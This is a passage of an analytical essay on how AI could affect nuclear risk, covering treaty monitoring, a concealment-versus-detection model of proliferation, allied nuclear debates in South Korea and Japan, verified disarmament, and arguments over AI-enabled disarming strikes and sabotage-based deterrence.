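Better detection can achieve little when governments aren't willing to cooperate. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is nearly complete, but the treaty is still not in force. When New START expired, procedures for inspections and data exchanges already existed, and John Erath of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that Trump and Putin could choose to resume both and respect the treaty's limits.

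Politics is also the main constraint on talks among the three largest nuclear powers. Putin said the declaration from the Shenzhen summit set no ambitious goals, The Korea Times reports. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the United States and China last held a formal arms control meeting in November 2023, and that China declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. Better algorithms for analyzing satellite images would not have changed China's decision.

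In a small sign of movement before the summit, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. Trump said that China had offered to stop building nuclear weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own, which he called "a hard thing." If the two sides ever agree on numbers, China will have to decide how much of its mobile force to show. It might be willing to show more if remote checks could protect launchers on patrol.

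Better detection can also reduce risk without an agreement. If AI helps American analysts see that Russia has not built more launchers, planners have less reason to prepare for the worst case. But better detection can also raise risk, because software that finds more ambiguous tremors and suspicious buildings gives hostile governments more to accuse each other of. The effect depends partly on whether governments have a forum for raising questions before they make public accusations. New START had a commission for resolving compliance disputes, whereas Chinese and American officials have discussed the alleged 2020 test only quietly, on the sidelines of other meetings.

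## How AI could change the number of nuclear-armed states

Monitoring also affects how many states have nuclear weapons, because a government has less reason to start a secret program if it expects others to find it. For a tenth state to acquire them, its government must want them, be able to make them, and finish before anyone discovers the program and stops it, and AI could affect all three conditions.

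### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog model a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others notice. Their index is

index = *P* − *D*,

where *P* is the strength of concealment and *D* the strength of detection. *P* starts at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index starts at −30, with detection well ahead. These numbers are not measurements. Allison and Herzog chose them to reflect the common view that detection has the advantage today.

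*P* grows smoothly because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. It rises quickly at first and then levels off at 120, since even excellent advice can't remove physical limits. *D* grows in steps because governments have usually improved monitoring after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret program. In the standard case, *D* gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In a "moonshot" case, governments invest early, and *D* gains 12 points in year 1 and 10 points in each of years 3 and 6.

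The index then determines the chance that a program stays hidden. With standard monitoring, this chance is about 2 percent when concealment is ten points behind and about 88 percent when it is ten points ahead. It never exceeds 90 percent. Secret attempts begin once every 20 years on average, which is the rate if ten capable states each have a 0.5 percent chance of starting one in any year. Some scenarios add "opportunism," which raises that rate up to fourfold once concealment is far ahead.

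The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts over ten years.

| AI progress (doubling time of *P*) | Standard monitoring | Moonshot | Standard, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited (3 years) | 0.17 | Under 0.01 | 0.17 | Under 0.01 |
| Disruptive (25 months) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative (7 months) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

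An expected 0.40 undetected attempts means a 33 percent chance of at least one, and 1.44 means a 76 percent chance. Early investment in monitoring nearly eliminates the risk if AI improves slowly, but reduces it much less if AI improves very fast. In that case, Allison and Herzog think governments would gain more from restricting the enabling technology, for example through export controls, or from giving states fewer reasons to want the bomb.

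### How much the assumed curves decide

Allison and Herzog call the index a way to structure analysis rather than a prediction. It leaves out alliances, regional rivalries and domestic politics. It also treats attempts as independent, although one state's program could easily prompt another's.

Without opportunism, the result depends almost entirely on when the two curves cross. Before they cross, others discover nearly every attempt. Afterward, about nine in ten attempts escape discovery, so each further year adds roughly 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 to the expected number of nuclear-armed states. In the limited case, the curves cross after 6.3 years, and the remaining 3.7 years add 0.17. In the transformative case, they cross after 1.1 years, and the remaining 8.9 years add 0.40. The moonshot barely helps in the transformative case because it delays the crossing by only about four months.

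The concealment and detection curves cross because the ceiling for concealment is about twice the level that standard monitoring reaches. If the ceiling were 40 instead of 120, the expected number would stay below 0.01 however fast AI improved. Allison and Herzog tested ceilings from 100 to 140, all above the level detection reaches even with the moonshot. Their robustness checks can't show whether concealment will overtake detection, because they assumed in every version that it could.

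The growth rates are also taken from other subjects. Some AI capabilities have doubled in seven months, but nobody has measured how quickly states are getting better at hiding an enrichment plant. *P* combines help with building a weapon and help with hiding the work, and AI could help greatly with the first but little with the second. Detection may also improve steadily, rather than only in occasional steps, because companies improve satellites and image analysis for commercial reasons too.

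Raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10 to 15 percent would cut the risk in the fastest cases by about 6 percent, because the share of attempts that escape discovery would fall from 90 to 85 percent. Allison and Herzog's finding that it would halve the risk doesn't follow from the formula.

Finally, the model covers only programs that nobody discovers. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, even though other governments knew what it was doing. Better detection would not have stopped it unless someone had been willing to act.

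### Why technology has helped so few states

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. A state that gets access to a technology still has to learn to use it and fit it into a large, complicated program, while other governments respond with export controls, sabotage and closer monitoring.

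Montgomery's main example is the network through which the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan had stolen European plans for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The plans were incomplete and came without the designers' unwritten know-how. By one estimate Montgomery cites, Pakistan needed six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges themselves needed an average of two. The network's shipments also helped American and British intelligence trace it, which led to the interception of a ship carrying parts to Libya in 2003. North Korea later made good use of the technology, but its first test used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward.

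Allison and Herzog reply that AI spreads differently from specialized equipment. Companies and individuals already use it, so a government can recruit people with experience. Allison and Herzog compare this to Ukraine, where people who had raced drones for fun formed the core of the military's drone operations. AI might also supply some of the know-how that Khan's customers lacked, and if the model runs on a government's own computers, there is no shipment to intercept.

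This is a good answer to Montgomery's point about knowledge, but a weapon also needs fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), and producing it takes large facilities, specialized supplies and time. Montgomery notes that a building full of 3D-printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of ordinary ones, and heat is one of the signs analysts look for.

South Korea shows how much access to fissile material matters. It has advanced industry and a large civilian nuclear program, but an agreement with the United States has restricted its production of fissile material. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, estimates that South Korea would need more than two years just to produce the material. Japan, which already has plutonium and can enrich uranium, could have a weapon within a year. Daniel Sneider reports both estimates in *How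 the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan's Nuclear Strategy* (Korea Economic Institute of America, 2026).

For the next several years, the need for fissile material will probably do more to limit the number of new nuclear states than AI will do to increase it. This could change if AI made the industrial plants that produce the material much easier to build and run, but those plants could still be found.

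### What AI does to the desire for a bomb

Most states that could build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, so a change in governments' willingness to build them could matter more than a change in their ability. The model is consistent with this, since its highest figures come from states becoming more willing to try.

A government may want nuclear weapons because it fears falling behind a rival's AI-equipped forces. Pimpale suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, so a country with an AI lead could build forces that its rivals can't match. For a non-nuclear state, a few nuclear weapons might look like the only way to compensate. But the same lead would make a small arsenal easier to find and destroy, so it would offer less protection. There is no good evidence yet on which effect would be stronger.

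AI could also make nuclear weapons less useful to a state by improving its conventional missiles and surveillance enough to threaten what an attacker values most. Nishida (2025) argues that Japan would do better to strengthen its alliance with the United States and acquire conventional long-range weapons than to build its own bomb, unless the alliance collapses. However, such weapons can alarm a nuclear-armed neighbor. South Korean missiles that could reliably hit North Korea's launchers might reduce South Korea's interest in building a bomb but also give North Korea a reason to automate its retaliation.

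More reliable detection discourages a state from seeking nuclear weapons mainly by making the period before it has a usable one more dangerous. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government thinks the harm from being attacked during this period would be three times as great as the benefit of having the bomb. The attempt makes sense only if the chance of discovery and attack is below 25 percent. If AI raised that chance from 20 to 40 percent, the government would probably give up the idea. However, a government that lost its main ally might value the bomb twice as much, and would then accept any risk below 40 percent.

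### South Korea and Japan in 2026

Public demand for nuclear weapons is strongest in South Korea. In February 2026, a record 80 percent of South Koreans supported having their own, according to the Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026*. Confidence that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend the country had also risen ten points in a year, to 59 percent, so doubt about American protection can't explain all of the demand. Support fell to 63 percent when the question mentioned international sanctions, and to 52 percent when it mentioned the withdrawal of American troops.

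A Gallup Korea poll in late August found 65 percent in favor of South Korea having nuclear weapons and 30 percent against, as the Korean outlet iNews24 reported in 김 (2026), *"우리나라도 핵무장 해야" 국민 65%가 찬성*. The Taiwanese report 詹 (2026), *韓國民調*, says the poll came a week after a major military exercise with the United States, which President Trump had ordered sharply reduced. In the same poll, 70 percent thought South Korea's forces were stronger than the North's. At least 35 percent must therefore believe this and still want nuclear weapons, so better conventional forces, with or without AI, may not satisfy them. Demand might be even higher if people thought those forces were weaker.

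Officials and experts are much less enthusiastic than the public. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) reports a CSIS survey in which 75 percent of South Korean and nearly 80 percent of Japanese "strategic elites" opposed nuclear weapons for their country or were unsure. *Breaking Bad* (Cha, 2026) describes a 2024 survey in which 34 percent of South Korean elites were in favor, so elite support does not seem to be rising with the public's.

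But the CSIS survey found that support in either country could grow quickly if the other went first, perhaps more than it would after a cut in American troops. If each had a 5 percent chance of building a bomb on its own over ten years, and an even chance of following the other, the expected number of new nuclear states would be about 0.15, rather than the 0.10 given by a model that treats their attempts as independent. Reliable monitoring could help, because a false rumor about one country's program could start a real one in the other.

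Japan's current debate is mostly about American nuclear weapons. Its Three Non-Nuclear Principles of 1967 rule out possessing nuclear weapons, producing them or allowing them into the country. The government is considering keeping the principles but allowing the weapons in during an emergency, according to a Kyodo report carried by Xinhua's *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026). It plans to finish its new security strategy by the end of the year.

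Albessard (2026), in *Japan and Nuclear Weapons*, interprets Japan's nuclear debate as more an effort to strengthen the alliance with the United States than a step toward a Japanese bomb. Government studies in 1968, 1970 and 1995 each found that the disadvantages of a weapons program would outweigh the benefits. Albessard finds it inconceivable that Japan could run such a program without China, North Korea or Russia noticing or retaliating, so Japan would be less safe while the program was under way. If Japan already cannot hide a program, better AI detection would do little more to discourage it from starting one, but AI that made a program possible to hide could weaken its restraint.

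American policy may matter more than any of this technology. Trump has at times suggested that he might not oppose allies who wanted nuclear weapons, and Kurlantzick, in *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy*, expects that this would make sanctions on South Korea less likely. He also reports that Washington agreed in late 2025 to let South Korea enrich uranium to 20 percent, well below weapons grade, for civilian use. However, 71 percent of Americans opposed South Korean nuclear weapons in a survey reported in The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026).

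### The Middle East and Europe

Iran stayed close to having a bomb without building one, hoping this would deter attacks and leave room for diplomacy, but Israel and the United States attacked it anyway. Sneider's article for KEI quotes the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda, who thinks Iran was close enough to a weapon to justify a preventive attack but unwilling to build the weapon that might have prevented it.

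Governments could draw opposite lessons from this. One might stay far from the nuclear threshold, while another might cross it as quickly and secretly as possible, especially if it thinks nuclear weapons have protected North Korea from the same treatment. AI that detects early preparations would give a state more reason to stay away from the threshold if its enemies can safely attack it. A state that believes it can hide its preparations, or that has a powerful protector, may be more inclined to cross.

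Iran's next steps could affect whether its neighbors seek nuclear weapons. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that his country would develop a nuclear bomb if Iran did. The defense pact that Saudi Arabia signed with Pakistan in 2025 may reduce its need for a bomb of its own.

European governments have similar doubts about American protection, but they have nuclear-armed neighbors to turn to. Kurlantzick reports that France and the United Kingdom are exploring a wider role for their arsenals in protecting allies. If this works, Europe could rely less on the United States without any more countries acquiring nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom could also face more crises in which they might have to carry out a nuclear threat.

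Most of these pressures, including North Korea's arsenal, China's buildup, the war in Iran and doubts about Washington, would exist without AI. AI has so far added little to the demand for nuclear weapons, but it could add more if states start to see AI-equipped rivals as a threat to their survival.

### Whether more nuclear states means more risk

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world safer. He reasoned that a war against a nuclear-armed state could do an attacker far more harm than any conquest is worth, so even a small arsenal should make leaders cautious, as long as some of it would survive an attack. New nuclear states would have the same strong reasons for restraint as the old ones.

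Scott Sagan answered that the organizations that control nuclear weapons don't always do what a rational leader would want. Officers may favor preventive war, neglect the measures that would let weapons survive an attack, or follow routines that lead to accidents. New nuclear states may also have weak civilian control over their militaries.

Both sides can point to India and Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought in 1999 and again in 2025. Neither war went nuclear, as Waltz would have expected, but having nuclear weapons did not keep the two countries from fighting. As with the Cold War false alarms, a few cases that ended without nuclear use are not enough to show how large the danger was.

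The dispute looks different if the question is only about nuclear war. Two rivals without nuclear weapons can't fight a nuclear war with each other, so acquiring them can only raise that risk, even if it prevents conventional wars. South Korea already faces a nuclear-armed opponent, so having its own nuclear weapons could in principle lower the risk by deterring a North Korean strike. The American threat to retaliate already does this to the extent that North Korea believes it.

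Even if Waltz is right about mature arsenals, a state must first get through a period when it has few nuclear weapons or none. Cha (2024) warns that a South Korean nuclear program could set off a chain of programs in other states and tempt North Korea to strike first. AI may prolong this dangerous period, because if attackers can track launchers better, a new nuclear state needs more weapons to be sure that some would survive a strike. An attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each launcher would have a 35 percent chance of destroying all ten in a new arsenal, compared with 0.5 percent for all 50 in the earlier example.

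AI could also make nuclear weapons spread faster, and Waltz's argument depends on gradual spread. He preferred gradual spread to none, but also to rapid spread, because states need time to adjust. Montgomery notes that Waltz later called the actual pace "glacial." Sagan's view is therefore the better guide to new nuclear states over the next decade, at least for the risk of nuclear war.

The effect on total risk may still be modest. Suppose each new nuclear state adds 0.1 percentage points (an invented figure) to the 1 percent yearly baseline used earlier. In Allison and Herzog's model without opportunism, the fastest AI progress leads to 0.23 more undetected attempts per decade than the slowest. If all of these attempts produced nuclear states, the yearly risk would be about 0.02 points higher at the end of the decade. With opportunism, the increase would be about 0.13 points, enough to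 cancel the reduction in risk from false alarms and unauthorized use in the earlier example.

### Whether AI could help a state disarm

South Africa is the only state that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up, by Montgomery's count. Its main reasons were political, since it gave them up around 1990, as its regional wars and apartheid were ending. Inspectors then had to work through years of plant records to judge whether it had declared all of its enriched uranium. AI could help by searching decades of records for entries that don't match. It couldn't recover records that the state had destroyed, or prove that nobody had kept a second set.

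Better detection could also reassure a government giving up its nuclear weapons that its rivals were not secretly rearming, and stronger conventional forces could partly replace those weapons. But if AI made it faster to rebuild a bomb, rivals would be less confident that the government's disarmament would last. Faster rebuilding might also make disarming easier for the government, since it could reverse the decision if the world became more dangerous.

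A government would still have to believe that it could live safely without nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and the United Kingdom, and Russia later invaded. Ukraine never had full control of those weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it. But any government thinking of disarming will remember what happened, and better verification would do little to reassure it.

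## Whether superintelligence could end the nuclear era

The nuclear era would end only if every nuclear state disarmed, or if one of them could take away the others' weapons by attack or threat. South Africa's disarmament didn't end it because other countries kept their weapons. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might make either outcome possible. It could improve inspections until rivals trusted each other enough to disarm, or it could give one government such an advantage that its rivals' weapons no longer protected them. Nobody has built such AI, so the evidence consists of arguments about physics, cost and how governments behave.

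### Why the last few warheads matter most

Verification has to become more accurate as arsenals shrink. A 2010 essay in The New Atlantis points out that if two countries may each deploy 1,550 warheads, it would make little difference if one hid 16 more, an excess of only 1 percent. If the limit were 20, the same 16 would nearly double the cheater's arsenal. If it were zero, the cheater would be the only country with nuclear weapons.

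Nuclear material is also hard to find. According to the essay, detectors can pick up shielded material only from a few feet or even inches away. Governments may not know exactly how much they have produced. In 2003, Japanese officials acknowledged that 206 kilograms of plutonium had gone unaccounted for at one plant over fifteen years. By the IAEA's planning figure, that would be enough for about 25 bombs, though such a gap need not mean theft.

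Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a particular rival has hidden some warheads. Inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding such a stock if it exists, and they find nothing. The chance that the rival is cheating falls to about 9 percent. But the government has eight nuclear-armed neighbors and rivals. If it distrusts them all equally and inspectors find nothing in any of them, there is still a 53 percent chance that at least one is cheating. If superintelligence raised the detection rate to 99 percent, that chance would fall to about 8 percent, which might still be too high for a government about to give up its last weapon.

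### What AI would have to provide

To end the nuclear era, AI would first have to provide nearly complete monitoring. It can't make a detector sense radiation through thick shielding, but a hidden arsenal also needs guards, technicians and money. A superintelligent system could search production records, purchases and satellite images for signs of all three. Surveillance this thorough would expose many other secrets, and in 2010 several governments were still refusing even the IAEA's voluntary extra inspections.

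The inspector would also have to be neutral. The New Atlantis essay notes that inspectors who learn how many warheads a state has dismantled and how much plutonium came out of them can calculate how much plutonium each one contained, which the United States keeps secret. An AI inspector could in principle examine everything, report only whether the warheads were genuine, and erase the measurements. But a state whose own AI was years behind might be unable to tell whether a rival had tampered with the inspector. It might prefer two simpler systems, one built by each side.

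Promises to stay disarmed would also have to be credible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers one way to do this: writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. But a government could train another model without that rule. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the first model would therefore also have to block attempts to build the second, and doubts that the United States would bind itself this far.

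Finally, states would need protection in case someone had kept a few weapons anyway. Missile defense could help, since it works much better against a few warheads than against hundreds. But a state that finished a strong defense while its rivals were still reducing their arsenals would further weaken their shrinking deterrent. The alternative is to let states rearm, and Brookings (2012) argues that an abolition treaty would need clear rules for how the major powers could do so after a violation.

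### Rearming from zero

The right to rearm creates its own danger. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop deterrence theory, argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that after disarmament "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." He expected former nuclear states to keep the people, plans and perhaps hidden material to rebuild quickly, and to assume that the others had done the same. If a major war seemed likely, they would race to rearm, and the first to finish could attack its rivals' nuclear facilities or demand their surrender.

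The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that a government would weigh the consequences before rearming, so it could resist the urge to strike first. This is a fair correction, and a world where starting a nuclear war takes weeks is safer from false alarms than one where it takes minutes. But Schelling was mainly worried about countries already fighting a major war, when governments accept consequences they would reject in peacetime.

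AI could make such a rearmament race either safer or more dangerous. Suppose every state needs eight weeks to rebuild a weapon, and a cheater starts six weeks before the others notice. The cheater then has a nuclear monopoly for six weeks. If AI cuts the detection delay to one week, the monopoly lasts one week. But if the cheater's superior AI also lets it rebuild in two weeks while everyone else still needs eight, the monopoly lasts seven weeks, one week longer than without AI. Verified disarmament therefore probably requires the main powers to have roughly equal AI, or to share it. A large lead for one of them would give the others a good reason to keep their weapons.

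### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

A state with a large AI lead might instead try to disarm its rivals by force. Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept such a strike out of reach. The attacker would have to destroy the silos, find and destroy the submarines and mobile launchers, act before the victim launched, intercept whatever survived, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks AI could make the necessary satellites, underwater drones and interceptors cheap enough to build in huge numbers. His longer analysis, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could develop this capability in two to five years.

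The argument does not require superintelligence, but it needs several other things to be true:

- By the mid-2030s, AI can do most programming and nearly all routine office work, and is improving at engineering.
- The United States or China is well ahead of the other in AI, and stays ahead while it builds the hardware.
- Cheaper design and management lead to much cheaper satellites and interceptors.
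- The attack comes by surprise in peacetime, when most launchers are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea.
- Missile defense can stop nearly everything that survives.
- The attacker's leaders are willing to try. Pimpale thinks accurate, low-yield warheads could cut the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make the idea more thinkable.

AI agents can already complete some software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the first assumption seems more plausible than it did a year or two ago. The assumptions about hardware and the size of the lead are harder to defend.

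### How cheap the hardware would have to be

Pimpale supports his cost argument with the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of spending, administration about another fifth, and production the rest. If production is 40 percent of the total and half of that is physical work and raw materials, a fifth of the cost would remain even if all the intellectual work became free. Costs would then fall fivefold rather than the tenfold he expects. He partly answers this by pointing out that the components a company buys also contain a lot of engineering labor. A device for determining a satellite's orientation can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

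The difference between a fivefold and a tenfold saving matters a great deal. CBO's estimate for an orbital layer works out to about $95 million per interceptor over 20 years, so the roughly 100,000 orbital interceptors Pimpale has in mind would cost $9.5 trillion over that period. With a tenfold saving, they would cost about $48 billion a year, which a superpower could afford. With a fivefold saving, they would cost $95 billion a year, not including the satellites, drones and missiles.

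That fleet could engage about 128 missiles launched at once if it worked as well as the one CBO priced. This might be enough to handle the missiles left after an extremely successful first strike. But *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 orbital interceptors, so 100,000 interceptors could handle only about 60 missiles.

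Pimpale also uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralizing it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and makes defense cheaper. That is a hundredfold cut, whereas a tenfold cut would only make the prices equal. He refers to savings of "orders of magnitude" in his longer analysis, but the accounts he cites do not support a hundredfold saving.

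### Physical limits and the length of the lead

Faster research could undermine some of the reassuring evidence about submarines. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that from 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress. When the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, sensing science would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected for the end of its service life. On this assumption, sensors otherwise expected in the 2050s could be available in the early 2030s.

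This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. Better research cannot change the fact that seawater absorbs radar waves, and Pimpale acknowledges that AI eventually stops speeding up a project that is waiting for the results of experiments. Once the research is done, someone still has to manufacture the sensors, place them across the oceans and keep them working.

The attacker also has to keep its lead throughout that time. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If it stayed that short, China would have the same AI well before the United States could finish a buildup that takes two to five years. He expects the lead to grow as governments guard their secrets and AI speeds up its own development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this is less likely than supporters of an AI race believe, because current security can't stop a capable state from stealing a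 model. A stolen model would help less if the thief lacked the computing power to run and improve it, but it could still be enough to design decoys.

### An attack that has to work the first time

Stanford political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest reply to the idea of a disarming strike in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Because nobody could rehearse the attack, Fearon argues, even a superintelligent system couldn't reliably estimate the chance that thousands of uncertain steps would all go right. If a plan depended on 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance of them all working would be only 37 percent. Backup systems would let some steps fail without ruining the plan, but nobody could test the whole combination either.

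Besides building decoys, the victim can move its forces at random and send more submarines to sea. Random movement helps even against a very intelligent opponent, because it has no pattern to discover. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in large inland lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia, where enemy submarines can't follow them.

A state that no longer trusted its missiles to get through enemy defenses could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia's Poseidon underwater drone is already an example, and Fearon thinks near-perfect missile defense would give states a strong incentive to hide weapons close to their targets in advance. That would preserve deterrence but be very dangerous, because weapons hidden far from their owner's control could be lost, stolen or set off by mistake.

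Partial failure would still do the attacker enormous damage. By the formula given earlier, a first strike with a 95 percent chance of success is justified only if the prize is worth at least about 5 percent of the damage from retaliation. If retaliation would kill 100 million people, the attacker would have to value victory as highly as the lives of 5 million of its own citizens. Most leaders would not, but some might. Leaders whose industry no longer depended on human workers might take more risks with their own civilians, according to a reply to a comment on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*.

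Fearon's argument is convincing for the United States, Russia and, increasingly, China, at least for AI that still has to work through factories and armies. It is less convincing for superintelligence of unlimited ability. He has no answer to AI that could control the minds of the people in a nuclear command system, though he considers such AI fanciful. His argument also applies only to states whose forces are hard to find. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably couldn't disarm China, which has its own AI industry, but that smaller nuclear powers would be much easier targets. Russia has a large arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the paper predicts that its position will erode over time.

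### Coercion without an attack

A state known to be capable of a disarming strike might never need to carry one out. Pimpale compares a secret buildup with a public one. A secret buildup gives the victim less time to respond, but it is useful only if the attack takes place, and a spy could reveal it. A public buildup might persuade a rival to give in without a fight, but the rival would also see what it had to counter.

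Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the most important question is whether AI breaks nuclear deterrence, not who develops it first. The leading state could demand tribute or annex territory if deterrence broke. Otherwise, the winner of the AI race would not "rule the world." It could win more wars in third countries, but it could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. On this view, a United States that lost the race would lose much of its influence abroad but could still defend its own territory.

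This framing is useful, but deterrence can also weaken by degrees. Fearon compares a war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy but has kept its weapons despite American pressure. Winter-Levy and Lalwani similarly say in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but that this gives the United States little leverage over issues Russia cares about enough.

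A leading state could try to get around this by making many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war. After enough concessions, its rival might be too weak to resist. But as *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* acknowledges, nobody knows in advance which demand a frightened leader will refuse. A leader would be especially likely to refuse a demand to hand over all nuclear weapons. So coercion could probably win concessions on lesser issues well before it could eliminate a major power's nuclear arsenal, and each attempt would carry some risk of war.

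### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States may not wait to find out whether a rival's lead in AI would let it dominate them. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that raced toward superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with strikes on data centers. This threat would discourage states from racing. Hendrycks and his coauthors think states would already behave roughly this way, and that governments should make the arrangement more stable.

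Delaney splits the argument into three claims that must all hold, using the United States as the leader and China as the rival. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China then delays the American program by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three hold.

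The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States does not back down. Suppose one in ten such confrontations ended in nuclear war, an invented figure. That would add 1.7 percentage points to the risk over the whole period, more than the invented baseline of 1 percent for one year. Delaney's percentages are personal judgments, but they show that the plan could raise the risk of nuclear war.

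Critics doubt that the threat would be clear enough to deter anyone. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that each state would have to see how close its rival was to superintelligence, which is harder than the proposal assumes. A satellite can photograph a data center but not the model running inside. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that deterrence requires some level of progress that rivals can both recognize and interrupt in time. AI tends to improve in small steps, so a government could keep advancing without ever crossing an obvious line. Delaney replies that an unclear line can still deter, as it does when a military aircraft approaches a border, and that sabotage could start small and leave time to negotiate.

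*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM in AI Frontiers, argues that the race to superintelligence gives states reasons for conflict whether or not anyone adopts the strategy. This is a good point, but it doesn't show that planning for sabotage reduces the danger. Some measures that would make MAIM safer, such as building data centers far from cities and military bases, seem worthwhile in any case. Others have serious drawbacks. Leaving data centers open to foreign cyberattack might avoid a missile strike, but it would also make the models easier for criminals and other governments to steal.

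### The danger of getting there

Much of the danger arises because a future superpower can't easily promise to behave well. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney applies an older theory of Fearon's to this problem. Two rational states should usually prefer a bargain to a war, because war destroys things that both of them want. But a bargain is worthless to the weaker side if the stronger side will soon be able to break it without penalty. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50 percent chance of gaining that kind of dominance. A reader who had studied the question put the chance below 10 percent, but rivals could be afraid without knowing which estimate was right.

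*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* formally models how an AI race differs from ordinary nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives because it can still launch a second strike, whereas in the paper's AI race, a state that waits ends up completely dominated. This result depends on the assumption that the winner's AI would overcome the loser's nuclear weapons, which Fearon disputes. Leaders who believed Fearon could wait without expecting to be dominated.

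What states believe may matter more than who is right, because fear of a future disarming strike could push them into the risky precautions described earlier, such as launch on warning. Pimpale expects this to start before anyone has built the systems he describes. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research.

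Experts disagree about whether a faster transition would be safer. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, so a quick and open race might be more stable. Miles Brundage answers that racing leads developers to neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which seems unlikely in a race that both sides think could decide their survival.

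A dangerous transition could still be worthwhile if it permanently ended the risk of nuclear war. The table compares three cases, using the 1 percent yearly baseline and a hypothetical five-year transition with a 5 percent risk of nuclear war each year.

| Case | Chance of nuclear war within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt, 1% a year throughout | 18% | 39% |
| Attempt that ends the risk after five years | 23% | 23% |
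| Attempt with an even chance of ending the risk, otherwise back to 1% a year | 28% | 37% |

A transition that is sure to succeed makes the first 20 years more dangerous but brings a net benefit after about 25. If the transition is as likely to fail as to succeed, almost all of that benefit disappears, even over 50 years. The comparison also assumes that the end state carries no risk, which neither Schelling's disarmed world nor a world under one dominant power would achieve. States could reduce the danger of disarming by pausing at each stage until everyone was satisfied. *Stability at Low Numbers* (2019) notes that an earlier book on abolition raised the question of what the transition would look like but did not analyze it in detail.

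### Whether domination counts as a reduction

A nuclear disarming strike would itself be a nuclear war, since one side would have used nuclear weapons. An estimate of the risk of nuclear war should therefore count it, even if it killed only the tens of thousands that Pimpale thinks possible and prevented all later nuclear wars. An analyst could still argue that the strike reduced expected deaths.

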